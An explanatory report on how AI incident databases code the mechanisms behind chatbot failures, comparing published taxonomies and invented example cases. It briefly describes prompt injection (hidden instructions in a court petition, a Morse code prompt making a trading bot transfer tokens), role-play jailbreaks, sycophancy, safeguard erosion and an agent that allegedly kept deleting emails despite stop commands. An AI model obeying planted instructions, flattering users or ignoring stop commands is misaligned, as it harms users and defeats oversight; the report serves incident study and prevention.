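# Coding the failure mechanisms of generative AI and language-model incidents

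## What an incident record contains and what coding its mechanism means

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harmed someone or something, or came close to doing so. Since the late 2010s, several organisations have collected reports of such events in public databases, much as aviation authorities collect reports of accidents and near misses, so that developers and regulators can prevent similar incidents. Each database entry, called an incident record, describes one event and is usually based on news stories, sometimes on a lawsuit or a company's statement.

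The databases define an incident differently. For the AI Incident Database, it is an "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). Because the harm need only be alleged, the editors do not have to establish that the system caused it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reserves "incident" for harm that occurred and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard" (*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). The OECD's definition covers the use of a system as well as its malfunction, so an event can qualify even if the software worked as its makers intended.

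Coding an incident record means assigning it categories from a coding scheme, a list of categories with definitions. Two kinds of category matter for chatbots. The outcome is the bad output or action and the harm that followed. The mechanism is the process that produced the outcome, whether in the model, in the system around the model or in the way someone used it. In an invented case, a pharmacy chain's chatbot tells a customer that she can safely take two medicines together. She takes them and spends three days in hospital. A screenshot printed in a newspaper shows that the answer links to the chain's own leaflet, which warns against the combination.

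| Field | Code | Basis in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | False medical advice; customer hospitalised | Screenshot; the customer's account |
| Mechanism | Source-grounding failure (the system misread or miscited a source) | The linked leaflet contradicts the answer |

Without the link, the same advice and the same hospital stay might point to hallucination, a false statement that the model presented as fact without taking it from any source. If the customer had insisted that her doctor approved the combination and the chatbot had then given in, the mechanism might be sycophancy, in which a model sacrifices accuracy to agree with the user. The main reason to record a mechanism is that these versions would need different remedies, even though the outcome field would be the same in all of them.

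Most records have no mechanism code. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes a harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a causal and a domain taxonomy from the MIT AI Risk Repository, and Goals, Methods, and Failures, which deals with technical causes. In 2024, when the database held more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 coded under the Georgetown scheme and 188 under Goals, Methods, and Failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reported that nobody had applied any of the hosted schemes to the full database. Anyone who wants to know why recent chatbots failed will have to code most of the incidents themselves.

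### The three main collections

The Responsible AI Collaborative exists to run the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors, including Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, decide whether it describes a new incident, belongs with an existing one or falls outside the database. Atherton is also by far the largest contributor. The site's leaderboard credits him with 902 new incidents, against 93 for Khoa Lam, the next named contributor. The contents of the database therefore depend a good deal on where Atherton looks for incidents.

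A record in the AI Incident Database has a number, a title, an incident date and one or more linked reports, and it lists the alleged developers, deployers and harmed parties. The titles use cautious wording ("reportedly", "allegedly", "purportedly"), and the editors sometimes revise them. One record may also cover many occurrences. Paeth and colleagues describe disinformation campaigns that run for years and chatbot errors that recur across millions of users, both of which are hard to divide into single events. By mid-November 2026, the numbering on the database's front page had reached 1828.

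The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository is an independent project that Charlie Pownall founded in 2019. Volunteers compile it by hand, and it too accepts submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm", so the repository includes some events that the OECD would classify as hazards.

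The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect incidents. A news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". Under the method the OECD adopted in November 2024, a small language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the articles in each event the same way, and the event takes the majority label. Another model uses three articles, chosen by outlet ranking, to write the title and summary and fill in the harm type and severity. Finally, the system merges events with similar summaries.

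As a result, the OECD's site listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in September 2026, roughly ten times the number of records in the AI Incident Database. The OECD says it does not independently verify the information in the articles. The pipeline also attaches new articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. This matters for coding mechanisms because chat transcripts often surface months afterwards, in a lawsuit. A coder who starts from this monitor should use the machine-written summary to find the articles, then search for later coverage.

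### The parts of a chatbot

A chatbot is a program built around a language model. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model learned these probabilities from an enormous body of writing, in which true sentences and merely plausible ones look much alike, and the prediction step does not check whether a sentence is true.

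A model with only this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further in a stage called fine-tuning. They show it examples of good answers and ask people to rate or compare answers it has produced. Often they also train a second model to predict those ratings, then use it to score far more answers than people could read. The training makes highly rated answers more likely. Fine-tuning produces much of a chatbot's manner and also trains it to decline certain requests, which engineers call refusal training.

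The company that deploys the chatbot, called its operator, adds system instructions, usually hidden from the user, before the conversation. They are ordinary sentences that give the chatbot a name, a tone and a list of things to avoid. An airline and a companionship app can run on the same model with different instructions. Developers train models to prioritize these instructions over what the user types, but both reach the model as text, with no hard barrier between them.

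All of that text has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount that the model can process at once. The window holds the system instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the answer in progress. When a conversation outgrows it, the program typically drops or condenses the oldest part, and the model then answers without it. Some products also keep notes about a user between conversations, which the program inserts into the window.

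Many chatbots also retrieve documents. The program searches the web or a company's files and copies passages into the context window, and the model then writes an answer, often with links. An agent is a system in which the model's output can also trigger operations, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The system then adds the results to the context window as more text.

Filters are separate programs that inspect the model's inputs and outputs. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers. Fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs during the conversation, slower and more thorough ones examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for problems that both missed. A safeguard is anything intended to stop harmful output, including refusal training, system instructions and filters. Safeguards operate in different places, and one can fail while the others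 work.

### What a news report reveals about them

A journalist normally has the product's name, some quoted lines of the conversation and an account of what happened next, though even the name is often missing. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) summarises an analysis by the news site Cybernews of the 346 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded for 2025. In most of them, the reports did not identify a particular AI system. ChatGPT appeared in 35 cases, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. The high share of unidentified systems probably makes chatbot records look worse than they are, because 179 of the 346 incidents involved deepfake impersonation. The victim of a deepfake sees a video and cannot tell what made it, whereas someone who has talked to a chatbot generally knows which one it was.

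The parts inside the product are much harder to see. Next-word prediction produces every answer, so it cannot be used to tell one from another. A reader can sometimes infer retrieval from links in the answer. News stories seldom report the system instructions, the contents of the context window or the state of the filters, and they almost never report how human ratings affected a particular answer. Paeth and colleagues list the system's configuration among the facts that editors often cannot obtain. They add that developers may also lack complete information, because customers can alter a system or supply their own text to it, and logs can be incomplete or destroyed.

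Some records are exceptions and do give a coder useful evidence about the mechanism. In Incident 1383, a pseudonymous user who had customised ChatGPT into a "boyfriend" noticed the context window's limit and described intense grief when it reset. In Incident 1375, OpenAI allegedly did not alert Canadian police after ChatGPT flagged violent chats before a school shooting. The reporting shows that some form of detection worked and places the alleged failure in the company's response. Incident 1497 involves hidden instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court, apparently aimed at an AI system called Galileu. The mechanism is visible because other people could inspect the petition.

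Where such evidence is missing, a coder can leave the mechanism blank or mark it as a guess. Goals, Methods, and Failures labels each cause "known" or "potential" and stores the passage of the news report that the annotator relied on. This distinction takes little effort to record, and if coders are honest, a large share of the causes they code for chatbot incidents will probably be "potential".

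### The range of current entries

Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for May, June and July lists 148 new records, Incidents 1471 to 1618, and sorts them into ten groups. The largest group is scams and impersonation, with 27 records, followed by political influence operations, with 25. Chatbots and language models appear mainly in three other groups.

| Group in the roundup | Records | Examples |
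|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm or violence risks | 11 | GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a man's delusions before a suicide attempt (1569); ChatGPT-4o allegedly discouraged a pastor from seeking care before a pulmonary embolism (1609) |
| Legal, policy, journalism and formal-record failures | 19 | Westlaw CoCounsel reportedly generated false legal quotations (1572); a South African white paper reportedly included fictitious references (1548) |
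| Agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 | An OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta director's emails despite stop commands (1542); a Morse code prompt reportedly induced a Grok-linked trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens (1556) |

Atherton built these groups by broad theme, and none of them corresponds to a mechanism. The chatbot group includes incidents in which chatbots allegedly helped plan attacks or encouraged delusions. It also includes a suicide to which an AI-generated video allegedly contributed (1591), though that incident's title does not mention a chatbot. The agentic group includes both agents that went wrong in ordinary work and criminals who used AI to write phishing sites. Some language-model errors are in other groups, so anyone looking for chatbot failures has to search across groups. For example, the incident in which Grok reportedly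 misclassified a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu as a deepfake (1495) is grouped with political influence operations.

The group sizes also don't measure how often these incidents happen. Atherton warns that they partly reflect what he researched and processed in those months. For example, reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led him to search the local press and work backwards, which produced a cluster of older Kosovan records. The incident dates support this for chatbots as well. Only one of the 11 records in the chatbot group, the case of the AI-generated video, has an incident date within the three months, and nine date from 2024 or 2025. Of the 19 formal-record failures, 11 happened before 2026.

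Comparison with the preceding quarter is also difficult because the categories changed. Atherton's previous *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), which covers February to April, has 109 records, with 9 in the chatbot group and 10 among formal-record failures. It lists 7 agentic failures and 5 cybersecurity cases separately because it treats the cybersecurity cases as misuse, not malfunction. The later roundup combines both kinds in one group of 11, so the increase from 7 to 11 is at least partly due to the regrouping.

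## Choosing a scheme: the published category lists for language-model failures

Anyone coding the mechanisms of chatbot incidents can start from a published list instead of writing one. Several lists for generative AI have appeared since 2025. Their makers had different purposes, and the lists differ a good deal in which mechanisms they treat as separate.

It is useful to compare the lists by how they handle eight mechanisms. Hallucination, source-grounding failure and sycophancy appeared in the pharmacy case. In safeguard erosion, safeguards work early in a conversation but weaken as it grows longer. In persona breakdown, the model drops its assigned character or tone and becomes erratic or hostile, or acts as someone else. A jailbreak is wording that a user deliberately chooses to make a model produce what its safeguards should block. Prompt injection uses instructions that someone has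 placed in material the system processes, such as a web page or an email. In unguarded misuse, a person asks plainly for something harmful and the system complies.

### Fourteen failure modes from 499 incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) presents the list most closely tied to the public databases. The team, at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the taxonomy of AI system failures in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Deborah Raji and three co-authors, 2022). Raji and her colleagues had reviewed 283 reported incidents and argued that people discussing AI's harms too readily assume that the products work. Li and colleagues divided the taxonomy's category for implementation failures into three modes that suit generative systems better: hallucination, failure of commonsense reasoning, and failure to comply with contextual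 norms.

The Carnegie Mellon team's other large change was to add failure modes for use. Raji's taxonomy dealt with engineering failures, but in many of the new incidents the problem was how people used a system that worked. The team drew on themes in the data and on earlier literature for the new modes. To look for further candidates, they used the causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they arose before or after deployment.

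The incidents came from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. The researchers merged the two collections and kept the 499 incidents in which they judged a generative system to be at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and it defines an incident more broadly. The first two authors trained together on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and met periodically to discuss and settle every disagreement. They did not publish how often they had agreed before those discussions, so the paper doesn't show which modes were hard to distinguish.

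| Stage | Failure mode | Meaning in brief | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Problematic data collection and use | The developer gathered or used data indiscriminately, for example without consent | 86 |
| Design | Poor quality training data | The data is biased, lopsided or polluted | 25 |
| Design | Resource demands | Training and running the system takes a high physical or human toll | 3 |
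| Development and evaluation | Hallucination | The system presents false, misleading or inaccurate claims as facts | 56 |
| Development and evaluation | Failure of commonsense reasoning | The output is wrong because the system lacks basic logic | 2 |
| Development and evaluation | Failure of safety guardrails | A safety feature fails or creates a new problem | 13 |
| Development and evaluation | Failure to comply with contextual norms | The output does not meet the user's expectations, as with gibberish or parroted text | 36 |
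| Development and evaluation | Lack of robustness against adversarial prompting | The system misbehaves in response to adversarial prompts | 19 |
| Release | Lack of transparency about capabilities or limitations | The developer does not make clear how well the system performs | 3 |
| Release | Unanticipated use | The developer did not foresee a plausible use | 6 |
| Use | Undisclosed or unwelcome use | Someone used AI where others expected human work | 80 |
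| Use | Contested use | It is unclear whether anyone used AI | 7 |
| Use | Improper use | The user applied AI to professional work and did not review the output properly | 23 |
| Use | Malicious use | A bad actor used AI to harm others | 198 |

Coders could assign as many modes as applied, but they seldom used more than one. The counts add up to 557, so if every incident received at least one mode, at most 58 received two or more. This may be partly because coders were instructed to identify the issue that "most proximally contributed to the harm". Li and Bickersteth give an example with two modes in their conference slides, *Existing Risks of Generative AI*. In Incident 615, Colorado lawyer Zachariah Crabill filed a motion that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. They code it as hallucination, because the system invented the cases, and as improper use, because Crabill had not checked them.

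The version published at the AIES conference has the same counts as the earlier preprint but makes weaker claims about them. In the preprint, Li and colleagues wrote that use-related issues caused most incidents. In the published abstract, they write only that most incidents "are associated with" use-related failures, and in a new paragraph on limitations they call the analysis "strictly correlative". Anyone who cites the counts should follow the later wording. The names of two modes also vary within the paper. In the charts, poor quality training data appears as "data quality issues", and problematic data collection and use appears as "problems with data collection and processing".

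Only 219 of the 499 incidents in this dataset involved a system that produced text. Hallucination was prominent among them, whereas malicious use was the most common mode for every other type of output, largely because of deepfakes. Conversations that harmed the user were rare. The coders recorded emotional distress five times, loss of life five times and self-harm once, although they could record only two harms per incident and may have left some out. They read mostly about deepfakes and invented court cases, which probably explains much of what the scheme lacks, including separate modes for flattery and for safeguards that weaken over weeks of chatting. Li and colleagues also point out that the databases define an incident as a single event, which tends to exclude harm that builds up gradually.

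Two of the existing modes are too broad to be of much use for chatbots. Failure of safety guardrails covers safeguards that let something harmful through, but also safeguards that caused a new problem, such as refusing a harmless request, so its 13 incidents may not all be cases of harmful output getting past a safeguard. Failure to comply with contextual norms is defined by what the user expected. It easily covers a chatbot that suddenly insults its user, but a chatbot that assures a user his business plan is brilliant may be doing exactly what he expected. Unless that chatbot also makes a false claim, none of the 14 modes describes the failure.

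### A test of the definitions

A survey that most of the same team released in April 2026, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gives some evidence of how clear the modes are. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 people in the United States about short scenarios involving a fictional chatbot. They wrote 24 scenarios, two for each of 12 modes. They left out resource demands, which rarely appears in a single interaction, and adversarial prompting, which they considered redundant with modes such as malicious use and failure of safety guardrails.

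Before the survey, eight experts in responsible AI checked the scenarios, four to each. Each expert first chose the modes that best explained the outcome, then read the team's argument for the intended mode and said whether they agreed. At least three of the four agreed in 21 of the 24 scenarios, but this is a lenient test because they had just read that argument. Before reading it, at least three of the four had chosen a mode other than the intended one in six scenarios, though they may also have chosen the intended one. The team wrote each scenario to illustrate a single mode, so disagreement over real news reports is likely to be greater.

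Two of the disputed scenarios show how one failure can fit two categories. In one, the chatbot claims that no African country begins with the letter K. The team files this under failure of commonsense reasoning, but at least two experts rejected the argument for the intended mode, and many coders would surely call a false claim about Kenya a hallucination. In the other, the chatbot answers a student's question with long excerpts from a paywalled article. The team moved this scenario to problematic data collection and use after the experts' review, even though the 2025 paper gives parroting as an example of failure to comply with contextual norms. Both codes are defensible, since the contextual norms code describes what the chatbot did and the data collection code describes how the developer had obtained the text.

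Cases of invented law are similarly hard to code. A chatbot that cites a nonexistent local law is an example of hallucination, and a lawyer who copies output into a court filing without checking it is an example of improper use. A demand letter with nonexistent precedents is an example of lack of transparency about the system's limits, though hallucination is a plausible alternative. These modes describe different points in one chain of events, from the developer's warnings to the false statement and the user's failure to check it. A coder who has to pick only one mode is therefore deciding whom to hold responsible as well as what happened.

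The survey's second codebook, which covers opinions that participants expressed in their own words, is in some ways the better list for chatbots. It separates parroting from other poor output, restores adversarial prompting, and adds over-reliance and sycophancy. The sycophancy code applies when a participant "expresses dissatisfaction" with the sycophantic tendencies of generative AI, so it misses users who enjoyed the flattery and may be at greater risk. Anyone applying the code to incident records would have to redefine it around what the chatbot did.

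### RealHarm: ten categories from published conversations

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower set of incidents in more detail. The team, at the company Giskard, reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources. It kept only text conversations with an AI system for which a credible source had published all or a significant part of the exact exchange. The failure also had to be able to harm the deployer, the organisation that offered the chatbot, for example through bad publicity or a lawsuit. Sixty-eight unsafe conversations remained, and the team wrote a corrected version of each in which the chatbot behaves properly.

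From these conversations it derived ten hazard categories, and a conversation can belong to several:

- *Misinformation and Fabrication*: false, inaccurate or misleading information, including invented citations.
- *Interaction Disconnect*: answers that do not fit the context or flow of the conversation.
- *Operational Disruption*: departures from the system's guidelines after a user has compromised it.
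- *Unsettling Interaction*: erratic, aggressive, overly emotional or overly personal replies.
- *Vulnerable Individual Misguidance*: failure to react properly when the user is in danger, including encouragement of self-harm.
- *Brand Damaging Conduct*: replies that hurt the image of the company the chatbot represents.
- *Criminal Conduct*: encouragement of illegal or unethical behaviour.
- *Violence and Toxicity*: hateful remarks or the promotion of violence.
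- *Bias and Discrimination*: prejudice against individuals or groups.
- *Privacy Violation*: disclosure of personal or sensitive information.

Misinformation and Fabrication accounted for more than a third of the incidents, and Interaction Disconnect and Operational Disruption for about a tenth each.

Nearly all of these categories are outcomes. The dataset includes an exchange in which BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot that could search the internet, called the Dutch politician Marietje Schaake a terrorist. The exchange is coded only as misinformation. The code would be the same whether BlenderBot invented the accusation, found it on an unreliable page or misread an accurate one.

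Operational Disruption is the exception. Its definition requires a user to have compromised the system, "for example through prompt injection", but Le Jeune and colleagues' examples include unauthorised promises of free products and wrong information about a promotion, both of which a chatbot can produce without any attack. Two coders could reasonably disagree on such a case if one followed the definition and the other followed the examples.

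The study codes causes separately, but with only three values: flaws in the model (76% of incidents), intentional abuse (15%) and technical flaws (9%). A coder could usually apply these from a transcript. However, hallucination, sycophancy, safeguard erosion and persona breakdown would presumably all count as model flaws, and most of the difficult decisions about chatbots involve choosing among those four.

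### A taxonomy from Reddit posts

Many people who have a bad experience with a chatbot never reach a journalist, but some write about it online. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026) bases its categories on such posts. The team, mostly at Google, collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to pick out 575,000 that described harm from AI. The model then extracted short concepts from each of these posts, merged similar ones in batches, and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers gave it no existing taxonomy to start from.

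For coding mechanisms, the best feature of this taxonomy is the form of its definitions. The researchers instructed the model to describe, for every subcategory, the technical failure or condition that triggers the harm, the effect on the user, and the boundary with neighbouring subcategories. A human-made codebook could reasonably use the same form. The subcategories mix mechanisms, such as "Factual Hallucinations and Confabulations", with outcomes, such as "Wrongful Account Bans and Access Revocation". The most frequent category by far is user frustration, which applies to 45% of the posts but would not be useful in an incident database.

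The merging also lost some detail. Rowe and colleagues mention "sycophancy and excessive agreement" as an example of a concept the model found in the posts, but none of the 47 subcategories has that name. It may have gone into a broader one, perhaps on dependency or mental health crises, so a coder who applied the taxonomy could no longer count it separately. Jailbreaks and prompt injection share one subcategory, although the attacker is the user in a jailbreak and usually somebody else in a prompt injection.

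In Rowe and colleagues' study, two researchers also judged whether all, some or none of the labels that the model had given to each of 60 posts were correct. Their verdicts matched in 72% of cases, and after settling their differences they accepted 89% of the labels. The modest 72% agreement matters more for anyone planning to code by hand. The researchers attributed the disagreements to ambiguous posts and to harms with blurred boundaries, and news reports about chatbots often have both problems.

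### What AIAAIC and MIT offer

The AIAAIC Repository's own taxonomy classifies harms, so it works well for the outcome field but has no codes for the mechanism field. It has nine broad categories, including harm to autonomy, psychological harm, and societal and cultural harm, and its makers tested it on 39 incident reports. Li and colleagues borrowed heavily from it for their list of 41 harms.

The MIT AI Risk Repository has two taxonomies. A coder can quickly apply the causal taxonomy to a news report, and it separates misuse from malfunction. It distinguishes little else, because hallucination, sycophancy and safeguard erosion would normally all be coded as an unintentional act by an AI after deployment. The domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains in areas such as misinformation, malicious use and human-computer interaction. Rowe and colleagues judged that their Reddit taxonomy fully covered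 13 of these subdomains, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including AI welfare and the centralisation of power. The MIT list includes such topics because it maps risks that society might face, including some for which no incident record could exist yet.

Goals, Methods, and Failures does deal with technical causes, but its vocabulary comes mainly from systems that label or detect things.

### Which mechanisms have a category

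The table compares the four newer lists. A category listed without a comment clearly fits the mechanism. Where no category clearly fits, the table gives the one a coder would most likely use.

| Mechanism | Li and colleagues, 2025 | Le Jeune and colleagues (RealHarm) | Li and colleagues, 2026 survey | Rowe and colleagues (Reddit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Hallucination | Misinformation and Fabrication | Hallucination | Factual Hallucinations and Confabulations |
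| Source-grounding failure | None; Hallucination | None; Misinformation and Fabrication | None; Hallucination | None; Factual Hallucinations and Confabulations |
| Sycophancy | None | None; Vulnerable Individual Misguidance if the user was at risk | Sycophancy, in the opinions codebook only | None; an outcome such as AI Addiction, Dependency, and Over-reliance |
| Safeguard erosion | None; Failure of safety guardrails | None; Vulnerable Individual Misguidance or another outcome | None; Failure of safety guardrails | None; Severe Mental Health Crises and Self-Harm Facilitation, if that was the outcome |
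| Persona breakdown | None; Failure to comply with contextual norms | Unsettling Interaction, which also covers other disturbing replies | None; Failure to comply with contextual norms | None |
| Jailbreak | Lack of robustness against adversarial prompting | Operational Disruption | Lack of robustness against adversarial prompting, in the opinions codebook only | Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking Exploits |
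| Prompt injection | Shares the jailbreak category | Operational Disruption, if the user was the attacker | Shares the jailbreak category | Shares the jailbreak category |
| Unguarded misuse | Malicious use, with or without a safeguard | None; "intentional abuse" in the cause field | Malicious use, with or without a safeguard | None; outcomes such as Deepfake and Synthetic Media Abuse |

Hallucination is the only mechanism with an obvious category in all four lists, and in each list that category also includes source-grounding failures. No list has a category for safeguard erosion. The nearest, failure of safety guardrails, doesn't record whether the safeguard had worked earlier in the same conversation, so it doesn't distinguish erosion from a safeguard that never worked. Sycophancy is covered slightly better because of the survey's opinions codebook. Persona breakdown has a fairly close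 match only in RealHarm, but that category depends on how uncomfortable the replies were, so it might not cover a chatbot that drops its assigned role and cheerfully answers as someone else.

The missing categories limit what an older dataset can show. If sycophancy is absent from a table of counts by Li and colleagues, that may be because there was no code for it. Anyone who wants to know how often it occurred in those 499 incidents has to recode the reports.

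### Choosing by purpose

The 14 modes of Li and colleagues are probably the best starting point for a public database. The team derived them from records in the same databases, and they cover images and audio as well as text. The coded dataset is public, so an editor can look up how the team coded a similar incident. The list needs additions for chatbots, most of which can go under existing modes: source-grounding failure under hallucination, safeguard erosion under failure of safety guardrails, and jailbreak and prompt injection under adversarial prompting. This keeps the upper-level counts comparable with the 2025 figures. Sycophancy doesn't fit under any existing mode and would need its own.

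However, an editor should not adopt the team's rule for missing facts. When a report did not establish whether harm occurred, the coders assumed the worst. For instance, after a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been a mistake. This is tolerable in a statistical study, but in a public record that names a company, it would mean accusing the company on the basis of a guess.

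A company that logs its own chatbot's failures has more use for RealHarm. Its categories describe behaviour visible in a transcript, so support staff can apply them without knowing how the model works. They also seem to work for automatic screening. When Le Jeune and colleagues gave the ten definitions to GPT-4o, it flagged 61 of the 68 unsafe conversations and about 8% of the corrected ones, though this tested only whether it noticed a problem, not whether it chose the right category. The company should still add a mechanism field, because it can inspect the system instructions, the retrieved documents and the state of the filters, which journalists almost never can. The three broad causes are too broad to record that evidence in useful detail. The severity scale also needs replacing because it measures damage to the deployer, so an injury to a user would count as low if it attracted no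 publicity and did not disrupt the business.

Researchers who want to compare their results with earlier counts have to keep the 14 modes as published, faults included, and put any new codes in a separate column. Those looking for mechanisms nobody has named yet would do better with the Reddit method, provided someone reads the raw concepts before the model merges them. Both groups could improve on earlier studies with little effort by having several people code a sample of real reports, without seeing the intended answers, and publishing the agreement for each category. None of the four lists includes these agreement figures, so a coder has little idea which categories other people would apply the same way.

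## Separating the harmful output from what produced it

"Harmful content generation" is a convenient label for a chatbot incident because a coder can often apply it after reading one screenshot. Several schemes have a similar category. The MIT domain taxonomy has "Exposure to toxic content", which the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines to cover harmful advice as well as hate speech. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), which sets out the framework behind the Georgetown harm taxonomy, lists "detrimental content" among the common types of harm. These labels all describe an outcome, the text that someone received, and the same text can be produced in different ways.

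A chatbot can produce a hateful paragraph for several reasons. The model may have learned to write it from hateful pages in its training data, or the operator may have run the chatbot without a filter. A user may have manipulated the model, a long conversation may have weakened its safeguards, or someone at the company may have changed the system instructions. A bad instruction takes minutes to undo, but a problem in the training data may take months to fix. If a database codes all these incidents only as "harmful content", an engineer who searches it for incidents like her own will get them all together.

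The solution is to record the outcome and the mechanism in separate fields, as in the pharmacy case. The coder needs evidence for the mechanism itself and should not fill that field by rewording the outcome.

### One answer with five possible causes

In another invented case, an insurer offers its customers a wellbeing chatbot. A man who has lost his job tells it that he can't cope. The chatbot advises him to stop taking his antidepressants immediately and not to tell his doctor. He follows the advice, and ten days later he is in hospital. Whatever the cause, the outcome field would contain "dangerous medical advice to a distressed user; user hospitalised", but the mechanism field could hold any of five entries.

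| Mechanism field | What happened | Evidence that would point to it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quality training data | The model learned from forum posts in which people urge each other to quit medication | The model gives similar advice in new conversations, under varied wording and without the insurer's instructions | Remove such posts or fine-tune the model further |
| Missing filter | The insurer never switched on the filter for medical advice | Configuration records show that it was off, and the filter blocks the answer in a later test | Switch on the filter |
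| Manipulation by the user | The man told the chatbot to play a doctor who despises drugs | His earlier messages contain the role-play, and the model refuses the same question when someone asks it plainly | Train the model to refuse such set-ups |
| Safeguard erosion | The chatbot told him to see his doctor in the first week but later stopped doing so | The full, dated transcript shows the change, and a new conversation produces the safe answer | Repeat the safety instructions as the conversation grows |
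| Changed system instruction | The insurer rewrote the instructions to sound more supportive and deleted a line about medication | Dated versions of the instructions differ, and similar complaints began after the change | Restore the line |

A full transcript could reveal the role-play or the gradual change. For the other three causes, the coder would normally need the company's records. Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies keep such records, including the inputs and outputs, the model version and configuration, and a time-stamped log of fine-tuning and changes to safety layers. An outsider can ask the chatbot the same question again, but the result is weak evidence because the company may have updated the model since. The chatbot's output is also partly random, so the same question can get different answers on the same day.

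Coders should be particularly careful when they code a missing filter as the cause. A filter doesn't write anything, so something else must also explain why the model produced the advice. A harmful answer also doesn't show that there was no filter, because a filter can miss it. Le Jeune and colleagues ran ten moderation products on the 68 unsafe conversations in RealHarm, their collection of published chatbot failures. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 8 of them and Microsoft's Azure service flagged 33. Many of the products could not assess a whole conversation, and they had no reliable source for checking facts, so calm, friendly advice to stop taking a medicine would probably get past many of them.

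Suppose that a newspaper prints only a screenshot of the advice and an interview with the man's wife. A year later, the family sues and attaches the whole conversation to its complaint. The record would change as follows:

| Field | After the news story | After the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Dangerous medical advice to a distressed user; user hospitalised | Unchanged |
| Mechanism | Unknown | Safeguard erosion (potential) |
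| Basis for the mechanism | None; the screenshot shows only the answer | The chatbot recommended a doctor four times in the first week and never again |

The second code is still "potential" because the insurer might have changed its instructions after the first week, which could produce the same pattern.

### How coders recorded Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours because it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. The RealHarm dataset includes an exchange in which a user asks whether the Holocaust happened and Tay replies that "it was made up". Le Jeune and colleagues tag this exchange "misinformation" and "bias-discrimination". Both tags are accurate, but they describe only the reply. The team also coded causes, but the dataset format has no field for them, so Tay's entry doesn't show which cause they chose.

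The AI Incident Database's record of Tay, *Incident 6*, also has codes for the cause, but they are not much more informative. One field, from the first version of the Georgetown scheme, gives the type of failure and has three possible values. "Specification" meant that the system's behaviour did not match its designers' intentions, "robustness" that it became unsafe because of its environment or inputs, and "assurance" that nobody could adequately monitor or control it. The record has all three. Each is defensible, but an engineer couldn't tell from the three together what to repair.

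Software assigned the record's MIT codes. On the English page, the outcome is "Exposure to toxic content", the main cause is "AI" and the intent is "Unintentional". A Japanese copy, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 6*, has the same outcome code, but its main cause is "Human" and its intent is "Intentional". Its title is also longer and more cautious, so the copy may come from a later version of the record. Such a reversal is easy because the MIT scheme codes the cause as AI if the risk arises from the system's own actions, "such as generating harmful content", and as human if it arises from improper use, among other things. Tay generated harmful content after people had apparently misused it, so it fits both definitions. The first definition also makes it easy for a coder to infer the cause from the output alone.

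In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote that the company had put "a lot of filtering" in place and stress-tested Tay. He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability. PCWorld pointed out that Lee did not say how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay repeated their phrases and learned them.

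Repetition alone can't explain the exchange about the Holocaust, because the user's question contained no denial for Tay to repeat. If the published exchange is complete, the claim must have come from somewhere else, perhaps other users or Tay's original training data. A reasonable record would therefore list the outcome as Holocaust denial and other hateful posts, and the mechanism as "manipulation by users (potential)". It would cite Lee's statement as the basis and note that Microsoft had an interest in blaming attackers.

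### Causes and harms in the published schemes

Sidhu and colleagues divide incident taxonomies into those that classify the causes of incidents and those that classify the harms. They put the MIT causal taxonomy and Goals, Methods, and Failures in the first group, and the Georgetown taxonomy and the MIT domain taxonomy in the second. They don't regard this variety as a defect. Taxonomies of cause and harm describe different aspects of an incident, so a database can use both. Conflicting definitions of an incident, by contrast, cause difficulty because a definition determines who has legal obligations.

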